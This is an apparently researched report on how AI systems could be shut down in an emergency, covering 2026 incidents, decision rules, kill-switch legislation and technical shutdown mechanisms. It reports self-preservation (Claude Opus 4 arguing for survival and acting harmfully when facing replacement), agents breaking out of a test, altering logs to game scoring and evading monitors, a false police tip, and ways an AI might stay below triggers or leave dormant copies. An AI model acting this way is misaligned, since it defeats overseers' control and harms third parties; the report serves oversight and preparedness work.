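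Companies can strengthen these reactions on purpose. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes chatbots that respond to a user's goodbye by trying to make the user feel guilty or by hinting at something interesting still to come. In one experiment, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes before saying goodbye, and the researchers varied its reply. Manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer. The makers of these apps want people to use them more, but the same techniques would help an AI avoid being shut down.

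An AI facing shutdown could also ask its users for help. The petition experiments found that AI was best at getting action from people who already agreed with the cause, as attached users would. If such a request raised the share of users signing a petition by 20 percentage points among 1.2 million users, it would produce 240,000 extra signatures. The effect could be much smaller, because these users would not be paid to listen, or larger, because they would care far more about the subject. The company could prevent such a campaign by stopping the model before announcing the shutdown.

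### Company promises to retired models

Some people want AI systems protected for their own sake. Groups such as the AI Rights Institute campaign for this. Anthropic has adopted several policies in case its models' interests matter morally, though it does not claim to know whether they do.

Besides promising to keep its models' weights, Anthropic interviews each model before retiring it and records any preferences it expresses about future models, though it does not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued it. Claude Opus 3 said it would like to keep sharing its "musings and reflections", so Anthropic gave it a newsletter in which to publish essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand. Anthropic has not committed to do the same for other models,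 because the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

Anthropic also has a safety reason for these policies. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and it sometimes took harmful actions when the test left it no other option. A model may have less reason to resist retirement if it expects retirement to be temporary. This can work only for a model whose goals include its own survival, because storing a model's weights does not advance a task it is trying to finish in the world.

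### The argument that welfare makes AI harder to control

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks these policies are dangerous. In September 2026 he told Reuters that he shared Anthropic's focus on managing AI safely but saw risks in how it trained Claude (Dastin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief calls out Anthropic's approach to AI consciousness*). He makes the full argument in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (Suleyman, 2026). Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman expects a system trained this way to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, and he says controlling it "may well be impossible".

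He also calls Anthropic's reasoning circular. If the company trains Claude to express uncertainty about its inner life, Claude's expressions of uncertainty are not evidence that it has one. This is a strong point about the retirement interviews, and Anthropic partly concedes it by warning that the answers can depend on context. Suleyman goes further and says that AIs are not conscious, though he acknowledges that the science of consciousness is unsettled.

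His evidence that welfare training would weaken control is thinner. He describes the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that worked together to break into Hugging Face, and asks readers to imagine that they had also believed people were violating their rights. But by his own account, the agents were trying to get a high score on a test. The incident shows that agents can evade control without believing they have rights, but not how much worse that belief would make the problem. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on text that differed only in the passages about welfare, then comparing how often each obeyed an order to stop.

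Suleyman repeated the argument in a podcast interview that TechSpot reported on December 1. When asked whether Microsoft would adopt similar protections, he said, "Not while I'm around." Microsoft is drafting a code that would forbid its AI systems from resisting interruption or shutdown, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026).

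Anthropic asks for much the same behavior in its constitution for Claude, under which Claude should give very high priority to accepting correction from legitimate human overseers. Claude may object openly, but it should not lie, sabotage work or copy itself elsewhere to avoid being paused. So both companies want a model that people can switch off, and they disagree mainly about what to tell it in training.

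Concern that an AI might have interests is also compatible, in principle, with shutting it down. Governments can quarantine a person with a dangerous infection, even though that person has full legal rights. Switching off an AI may be less drastic, because people can run it again later. Someone who thinks an AI might have interests therefore has a reason to pause it rather than delete it, but not much reason to leave a dangerous system running. Telling operators that they are pausing a model might make them less reluctant to switch it off, as the students' reactions to the robot arm suggest.

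The reply is weaker where it relies on the model's agreement. Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight partly because Claude understands the reasons, and admits it is uncomfortable asking Claude to act in ways its own ethics might reject. A model that accepts shutdown because it finds the reasons convincing could stop accepting it if that changed. Suleyman would avoid that risk by never raising the subject, but models also learn about AI rights from ordinary training text.

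Caution and safety conflict most directly when responders want to delete a model permanently. In its constitution, Anthropic promises to keep model weights except "in extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them. In an emergency, a company might not yet have such an order. It would help to decide who may break the promise, and on what evidence, before the model or its users have a reason to argue about it.

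## Recognizing an emergency and deciding in time

Even operators who would never let an AI talk them out of a shutdown have to recognize when they need one. The first sign will probably be something their staff see every week, such as a crashed server, a strange login or an alert from a monitoring tool.

Each of these has an ordinary explanation. A crash may be a bug, a strange login may be a human hacker, and most alerts are false. Suppose a company's monitor catches 99% of dangerous agent sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If one session in 100,000 is dangerous, then out of 10 million sessions the monitor flags 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the alerts are real, and a reviewer who has just checked 99 false alarms will tend to expect another.

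Staff also choose their response based on what they think is wrong. If they blame a bug, they fix it and restart the system, and if they blame a hacker, they lock the hacker out and change the passwords. Neither response stops an AI that is causing the trouble.

### Three incidents in 2026

| Incident | Onset | Detection | Response | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Warning signs from May; break-in on July 11 | Alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19; link to Hugging Face found July 20 | OpenAI began stopping the test on July 19 | Hugging Face on July 16, OpenAI on July 21 |
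| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | Australian staff began checking on September 11 | OpenAI told the agency on September 10; news reports on September 24 |
| Claude's false police tip | July | About two months later | Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations | Anthropic on October 9 |

The Hugging Face break-in grew out of a test of hacking skill. OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software store, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the hacking test, where hacking is easy to explain away, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

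The agents' heavy use then crashed the software store on July 4. While restoring it, responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the gaps they knew about. This dealt with the security fault, but testing resumed on July 7 with the same kinds of agents, and some were back on the internet within about a day. The incident response leaders did not yet understand how much the agents were communicating, although another team had seen some of this communication nearly six weeks earlier.

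Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day OpenAI, unaware that its own agents were the attackers, contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, adds that the agents had put a lot of work into altering the logs of their actions, mainly to fool the test's automatic scoring.

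The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the test came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. On July 20 the two companies compared the stolen credentials they had found and realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

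Stopping every copy took longer. By July 23 staff had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI had trouble listing every place the models were running, even on its own machines.

The Medicare breach was much smaller, but news of it took longer to spread. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

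Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from government emails and text messages. OpenAI had recorded the breach by August 12, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It wrote to Services Australia on September 10, through an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later. Because the email described a "security vulnerability", they spent the next few days checking whether it was real. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

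That makes 92 days in all. Up to 54 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach, another 29 before it wrote to the agency, and nine more inside the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He had good reason to complain about the 29 days, but the longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach.

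In the third incident, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. A false tip from an AI looks the same as one from a person, so the police could hardly have raised the alarm themselves.

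These incidents are evidence that monitoring in mid-2026 missed serious misbehavior for days or months. They are weaker evidence about how staff respond once they understand a problem. OpenAI stopped the hacking test on the day of the decisive alert, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model involved.

### When stopping is worth the cost

Staff who can't tell whether an alert is real can still work out whether to act on it. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the loss that a shutdown would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of shutting down. On average, stopping avoids a loss of *p* × *L*, so it pays when

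*p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If a shutdown costs $5 billion, about four weeks of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the avoidable loss is $1 trillion, the threshold is

$5 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.5%.

The 1% alert from the start of this section would be enough to justify a shutdown if the danger were that large.

This is hard for an organization to accept, because at a probability of exactly 0.5%, 199 of every 200 shutdowns would be false alarms. Together, the 200 shutdowns would cost $1 trillion, the same as the loss they prevented. An executive who had ordered three or four unnecessary shutdowns would probably lose their job long before one prevented a disaster.

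The table shows how the threshold rises when one assumption changes.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| The shutdown has only a 50% chance of preventing the loss | 1% |
| Dependence on the AI raises the cost to $50 billion | 5% |
| There is only a 10% chance that the loss would be $1 trillion; otherwise it would be $10 billion | 4.6% |
| The company counts only its own losses, which cannot exceed $100 billion | 5% |
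| The person deciding fears blame for a false alarm as much as a further $45 billion loss | 4.8% |

The last row uses a different formula because the blame, *B*, follows only if the alarm is false. Stopping is then worthwhile when *p* > (*C* + *B*) ÷ (*L* + *B*). Several of these changes can apply at once. For example, a company that counted only $100 billion of the loss and would lose $50 billion by shutting down would wait until it was 50% sure the alarm was real.

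The simple rule treats the choice as now or never, but people can often wait for more evidence. Suppose a day's investigation would settle the question, and waiting would add *D* to the damage if the emergency is real. Stopping immediately is better than waiting when

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*).

For a slow problem that does $5 billion of extra damage in a day, the threshold is 50%, so investigating first makes sense unless the emergency is already more likely than not. If the system is spreading and a day's delay would add $500 billion, the threshold falls to about 1%. An AI whose copies doubled every 12 hours would go from one copy to 64 in three days. In the eight days between the break-in at Hugging Face and the decisive alert, it would reach about 65,000. (OpenAI's agents were not copying themselves in this way.)

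A serious weakness of the rule is that nobody has good numbers to put into it. There have been too few AI emergencies for anyone to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. If *L* includes human extinction, almost any alarm seems to justify almost any shutdown. The rule is more useful when stopping is cheap. If ending one test wastes $100,000 of computing and a break-in at another company would cost $50 million, staff should stop the test once the probability of a break-in reaches 0.2%. By that standard, the June 27 decision was a mistake even without hindsight, because responders already knew that agents were using a shared system in ways nobody had intended.

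### An exercise with an unknown attacker

A government has to decide whom to blame as well as whether to act. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes "Robot Insurgency", a two-hour exercise that RAND ran four times with a total of 50 people. About a third were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts. The participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the president on national security.

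In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. The response the players wanted depended on whom they suspected. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to get ahead of any Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly mobilize against China and ask for that help at the same time.

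A week later in the scenario, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories, and no one knows why. Players in all four runs wanted to shut down the affected machines but doubted the government could do it on a large scale. They had no list of what to unplug first, so they used the government's standard categories of critical infrastructure. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then.

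That pessimism comes partly from the script, in which the agents were already everywhere. The exercise also gave players a definite answer about the attacker after one game week, which officials might not get in a real crisis. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would want but not have. The players asked for faster ways to analyze an AI attack, communications that an AI could not compromise, backups for essential services and a private channel to China.

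They also identified some steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, including protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. These steps don't have to wait until the culprit is known. For example, isolating a data center stops attacks from it whether a Chinese spy or a rogue AI is using it.

### Fast and slow decisions in other emergencies

Nuclear power plants stop their reactors before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Independent sensors measure quantities such as pressure, coolant flow and power. If enough sensors (often two out of four) give readings beyond a preset limit, control rods drop into the core within seconds. Operators can also stop the reactor by hand without asking a manager. A needless stop costs far less than an accident. A 1,000 MW reactor that is off for a day loses 24,000 MWh of output, worth about $1.2 million at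 $50 per MWh.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows the limits of this approach. The reactor shut itself down within seconds of the first fault, but the fuel was still producing heat. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water and took more than two hours to realize that a valve had stuck open. About half the core melted. People who stopped an AI could similarly misjudge the remaining danger if they didn't know what it had left behind.

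*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?*, by software engineer Steve Newman in Second Thoughts, gives examples of slower decisions. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on an unusually cold morning in January 1986 despite explicit warnings, and all seven people aboard died. In 2005 the mayor of New Orleans put off ordering an evacuation until the day before Hurricane Katrina arrived, and more than 70,000 people did not get out. In 2022 NASA left its Artemis I rocket on the launch pad as a storm approached, because moving it would have caused a long delay. By the time the forecast was clear, it was too late.

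In each case, acting meant a certain and immediate loss, while the danger was only a possibility. There was always a reason to wait for one more forecast or analysis. Newman points out that people get no credit for success, because nobody would have seen the explosion that a postponed launch prevented. The reactor's designers avoided these pressures by choosing the limits in advance, when no particular launch or sale depended on the decision.

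People can also reverse a decision to stop. Newman's main example is OpenAI's board, which fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days under pressure from employees and investors. One reader replied that the board failed because it never gave a convincing reason, and that a shutdown would hold if there were a real reason for it. That is a fair answer if officials can publish the reason in time.

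### Preparing before the alarm

Under several proposals, decisions about an AI emergency would be made before one begins. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on what counts as a loss of control and how to detect it. They want developers to write escalation procedures and practice them regularly. They also want governments to consider requiring incident reports and protecting employees who raise concerns.

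*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from how hard it would be to regain control. Responders need a plan for cases where recovery would be "extremely costly". If recovery would be "impossible", a plan for afterward is useless, so the effort has to go into changing the conditions beforehand. For example, installing shutoffs at power plants that only people can operate, by hand, could turn an impossible recovery into a costly one.

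He then divides the costly cases into hostile ones, in which an AI works against people, and accidental ones, such as many agents interacting too fast for anyone to supervise. The proposed responses have three levels.

| Level | Against a hostile AI | After an accidental loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI programs that counter it | Automatic kill switches, sealed test environments, human checkpoints |
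| 1 | Closing networks, denying it compute, international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, separation of national networks, limits on compute |
| 2 | Cutting power and production, even with catastrophic side effects | Shutdowns in several countries, cutting links across borders |

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from removing the threat, because a contained AI could leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again when power and networks return. He also argues that officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if food, medicine and electricity supplies can survive it. In the decision rule, such preparation lowers *C* and therefore the threshold.

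An agreed trigger has to depend on something people can see at the time. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts losses of control by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. The mildest degree, "deviation", covers those that cause less economic damage than the threshold US agencies use to define a national-level event. The three incidents of 2026 would presumably all be deviations. The scale suits laws and statistics, but it is a poor trigger for a shutdown because the damage may still be small when stopping would help most.

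OpenAI is working on triggers based on behavior instead. Its plan after the Hugging Face incident lists trying to get around a boundary, coordinating with other agents without authorization, and bypassing another company's security. If the company had treated any of these as a reason to stop in May, it would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

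Reporting deadlines apply at a later stage. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of them. The European Union's code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

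If a five-day deadline had applied to that agent, it would have cut most of the 29 days that OpenAI took to write to Services Australia. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the problem. Coverage also has gaps. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the hacking. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary system for disclosing such cases, with six reports.

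Drills would show whether any of this works. A useful drill would stop a real service at a quiet hour, time each step from the alert to the shutdown of the last copy, and then search for copies that staff had missed. It would also test the restart. A week after Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Newman would give the decision to an independent body, much like the range safety officer who can destroy a rocket that veers off course.

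### The case against automatic triggers

If people hesitate, a machine could make the decision for them. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic "circuit breakers" for accidental cases, modeled on reactor shutdowns and the trading halts that follow a sharp fall in stock prices. He does not recommend them as the main defense against a hostile AI, because it would adapt. In a hostile case, he wants people to authorize each step and keep checking the result. But the first alert may not show whether the case is accidental or hostile.

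An AI that knows where a trigger is set can deliberately stay just below it, unlike the pressure in a reactor. According to The Next Web, the independent review of the Hugging Face incident found that the agents got past automated checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face but made less effort to hide from people. Reactor designers also know what pressure is dangerous, whereas researchers still disagree about which AI behavior gives the best warning of a loss of control.

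Outsiders could abuse an automatic trigger as well. A criminal or a foreign government that learned how to imitate the warning signs could switch off a hospital's AI, perhaps just before an attack that the AI would have helped to stop. False alarms will also occur without an attacker. If each of 200 sites has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, one of them will shut down needlessly about every five days. Staff who find this intolerable will raise the alarm threshold or disconnect the sensor.

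A trigger can also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. As prices neared the limit, investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The markets closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. Customers who expected an AI service to shut down might likewise rush to finish their work, adding load and confusing the people investigating.

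These objections are strong against a trigger that shuts down a whole company or region, but much weaker against one that pauses a single test or account, where a mistake does little harm and people can quickly correct it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing flagged activity still depends on someone answering the alert, so the company is working on software to end a test if nobody does. OpenAI also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a warning, which would bring the total time from warning to pause to about an hour. In July the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to controlling parts of several systems in under 13 hours.

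Restarting an AI automatically would be harder to justify. US stock trading resumes 15 minutes after most halts because the halts are meant to give investors time to think. An AI that restarted on a timer could continue whatever had set off the alarm.

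## Legal authority and built-in shutdown mechanisms

A company that wants to stop its own AI on its own servers doesn't need permission. If the company refuses, or the AI runs on machines that belong to someone else, officials need legal power to make others act. In October 2026, Colgan and colleagues concluded that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut a rogue AI's electricity fast enough. They think that if private firms won't act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts.

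### Why electricity law offers no quick cutoff

Electricity law is mainly about keeping customers supplied. According to Heatmap, the rules don't provide for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site, let alone because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A utility can usually disconnect a customer who doesn't pay or whose equipment endangers the grid, but a data center running a rogue AI may pay on time and use electricity normally.

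The closest thing to a federal power to cut off electricity is the emergency power that the Department of Energy used for its 2026 orders on backup generators. It lets the department require temporary connections and the generation, delivery or transmission of electricity. The law covers shortages of power, fuel and water, as well as "other causes", so government lawyers could argue that it applies to a rogue AI. But it doesn't mention cutting off a customer, and a court has already struck down one of the department's orders for exceeding its authority.

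The power to close networks is also poorly suited to stopping a dangerous AI. Under the Communications Act of 1934, the president can close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. No president has used this power against the internet, and an AI that escaped from an American company might not count as a threat of war.

A federal judge can issue a temporary order within hours, without hearing the other side, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. The Justice Department obtained one in April 2011 against Coreflood, a program that had infected about two million computers and stole banking passwords. The court let the government replace the program's control servers with its own, which then sent infected machines a command to stop running Coreflood. The case is a useful precedent for a court-ordered shutdown of hostile software,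 but investigators had already found the control servers and knew the stop command.

Officials would have much less to work with in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case, where a mid-sized firm's hacking agent runs in rented data center space and feeds the firm false logs. The building's operator usually can't see what a tenant's servers are doing, and might breach its contract by shutting them off. Officials would have to build a case from the victims' records, link the break-ins to particular servers and persuade a judge, while the agent adapted faster than its victims could respond.

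The white paper identifies five ways an order to cut the power could fail, including not knowing where the agent is running, backup power at the site, and several uncertainties about laws and institutions. An order that named only the utility would leave the backup generators running, so the order would also have to bind the data center's operator. It is unclear who would pay if the order cut off innocent tenants too. The agent might also use compute in another country, where an American order has no force.

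A utility might agree to cut the power as soon as the government asked, so a shutdown could happen faster than the legal analysis suggests. But officials couldn't count on this, because the utility's managers could reasonably fear lawsuits from other customers.

Export controls already give officials a quicker way to stop people from using a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed them on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the controls covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month. The controls worked because Anthropic ran the models itself and obeyed, but they would have done little to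 stop a copy that Anthropic could not reach.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would apply to AI systems developed with computing that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company offering the system to others must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would review both definitions every year. The bill would exempt personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

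Companies covered by the bill would have to be able to do four things:

- stop running the model;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

The sponsors also describe throttling, or slowing a system, as a required ability. Under the bill's text, the department would only have to consider requiring it, as part of a graduated response that could include disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. The department would also have to consider whether these measures might disrupt critical infrastructure.

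The department could order a shutdown or a lesser step once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the Commerce Department and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage also counts. The department could therefore issue an order before anyone was hurt, but not based only on a forecast that an incident would occur.

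The company would have to obey the order as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where it could, and confirm that it had acted, which the department would then verify. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours and could petition a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

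Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $185 million a day, so the fine would be

$20 million ÷ $185 million ≈ 11%

of what obeying might cost it. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, and executives would probably fear that more than the fine.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, collects supporters' arguments for the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI says that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network expects good controls to help American companies, because customers will trust AI with more important work if someone can stop it. The sponsors also cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut AI systems down. However,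 voters might answer differently if a shutdown meant losing a service they used every day.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) dismisses the bill as policy inspired by science fiction. The headline's claim has some merit, because if hospitals and banks depend on a model, anyone who hijacks its off switch can disrupt them all at once. But large AI companies can already stop their own services, so most of that danger exists without the bill. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute told Hall that talk of a single switch is "reductive" because AI involves so many connected technologies.

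The bill's biggest gap is that it may not cover the kind of incident that prompted it. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the bill covers only incidents that happen outside structured testing and only systems that companies offer to others. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The department could argue that the agents had left the test once they attacked another company, but Congress could settle the question by rewriting the definition.

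The bill would also fail to cover Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case. A mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to qualify, and an order to the developer would not affect servers it does not control. The bill gives the department no power over utilities, network companies or people who have downloaded a model's weights. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to do it. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the largest companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down.

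In late November 2026, the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, the newly elected House Democratic caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, he would have to reintroduce it.

### Europe, Britain and the states

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems, including some used in hiring, medicine and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to halt the system in a safe state using a stop button or similar procedure. The safe state matters because an AI that controls machinery may need to hand over to a person before it stops. But the article gives this control to the organization using a particular system, so pressing the button would not stop the same model for other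 customers. Another article lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply.

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed amending a cybersecurity bill to let a minister order UK data centers to shut down during an AI emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI, a campaign group that helped write the amendment, reports in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that more than ten members from several parties supported it.

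The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch on September 11, 2026. The Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). A spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would do little against superintelligent AI built in the United States.

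This reasoning is persuasive about models that run abroad but weaker against Sobel's amendment, because an AI attacking people from a data center in Britain would lose those computers if the building were shut down. Sobel had already acknowledged in a PoliticsHome article that the power would have limits and would not solve the problem of AI that is smarter than its engineers. The government also declined to support his separate bill to ban superintelligent AI, but was reported to be considering narrower measures (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

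Anthropic's Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches three days after the British refusal. His company would have to comply with such a rule, so his support makes the idea harder to dismiss as unrealistic thinking from outside the industry, but it does not settle what the switch should stop or who should control it.

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, requires safety plans and incident reports but not a shutdown capability. Texas requires equipment that can disconnect large new data centers during load shedding, so its utilities will have some of the hardware needed to shut down an AI, but not legal permission to use it for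 that purpose.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 could make a state-ordered shutdown harder. The act requires government restrictions on the lawful use of computers to be necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest in public health or safety. A shutdown in a real AI emergency should meet that standard, but a data center's owner could argue in court that officials had shut down more than necessary.

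Congress could also override state rules. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On November 19, one of its sponsors published a summary saying the bill would let states keep stricter laws, which Lieu also wants. Broadband Breakfast found that no revised text had followed.

### Four ways to build in a shutdown

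A legal order is useful only if somebody can carry it out. Companies use or plan to use three kinds of software control, and researchers have proposed building a fourth control into the chips.

| Mechanism | What it reaches | What it misses | Possible abuse | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoking access | Agents that need the operator's keys | Accounts the agent opened itself; copies with their own weights | Someone steals an administrator's login and locks out a hospital | Other programs share the key and stop too |
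| Stopping a service at every site | Copies on servers that the company or its partners control | Forgotten, stolen and downloaded copies | A hacker or employee takes the whole service down | A faulty command spreads everywhere |
| Autonomous shutdown | Activity that the monitor sees and recognizes | Behavior that the AI hides or that looks normal | An attacker imitates the warning signs | False alarms, or a broken monitor that never reacts |
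| Chip authorization | Every chip with the mechanism, whoever holds it | Older chips, ordinary processors, altered chips | Whoever controls the authorization disables a rival's computers | The authorization service fails and healthy chips stop |

An operator can cut off an AI agent's access to a service by invalidating the digital key it uses to prove its identity, ending any open sessions, and stopping it from obtaining a new key. Open sessions are easy to overlook because many services check the key once and then accept requests for an hour or so without checking again. The agent's software may keep running after its access is revoked, but it can no longer reach the database or bank account that the key opened.

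According to Axios, the maker of the Agent Kill Switch product says the product's order remains in effect even if the agent tries to evade it. That can be true only of access the product controls. When OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials in July, some were back on the internet soon after testing resumed.

To stop a service at every site, engineers first set the routing software to stop passing requests to the model. They then shut down the running copies in each data center. Control software normally replaces any copy that crashes, so they also set its target number of copies to zero. Next, they remove the servers' permission to load the weights. If the company encrypts its stored weights, withholding the decryption key makes those files unusable everywhere, but it doesn't affect a copy that a chip has already decrypted. Finally, the company's cloud partners take the same steps, and someone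 checks every site against a complete list.

A company can turn something off worldwide in under an hour if it has prepared the command and knows where to send it, as an outage at Google Cloud on June 12, 2025 illustrates. A faulty policy update spread around the world within seconds and crashed the software that checks customers' requests. Google had built a "red button" for turning off the part that failed, and engineers finished using it at every site about 40 minutes after the outage began. One large region took almost three hours to recover.

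OpenAI's planned shutdown system begins with an AI monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the text the model writes as it works through a problem. Under the 30-minute rule, staff still have to pause flagged activity themselves, but OpenAI wants software to carry out the shutdown by itself in severe cases.

Such a system can stop only what its monitor catches. According to Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Axios describes, the company ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of them every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. A shutdown that depended on a single run would have been reliable against only a fifth of these attacks. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. The results date from an earlier model, and ordinary misbehavior may be easier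 to spot than attacks written to test the monitor, but they are still a good reason to keep human alarms and outside checks.

**Chip authorization.** A rogue AI might block a command to stop by cutting its chips off from the network. Mark Nitzberg suggested to Hall that each data center chip should need a message every minute to keep working, so that cutting it off would stop it. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, proposed a similar "operating license" for AI chips.

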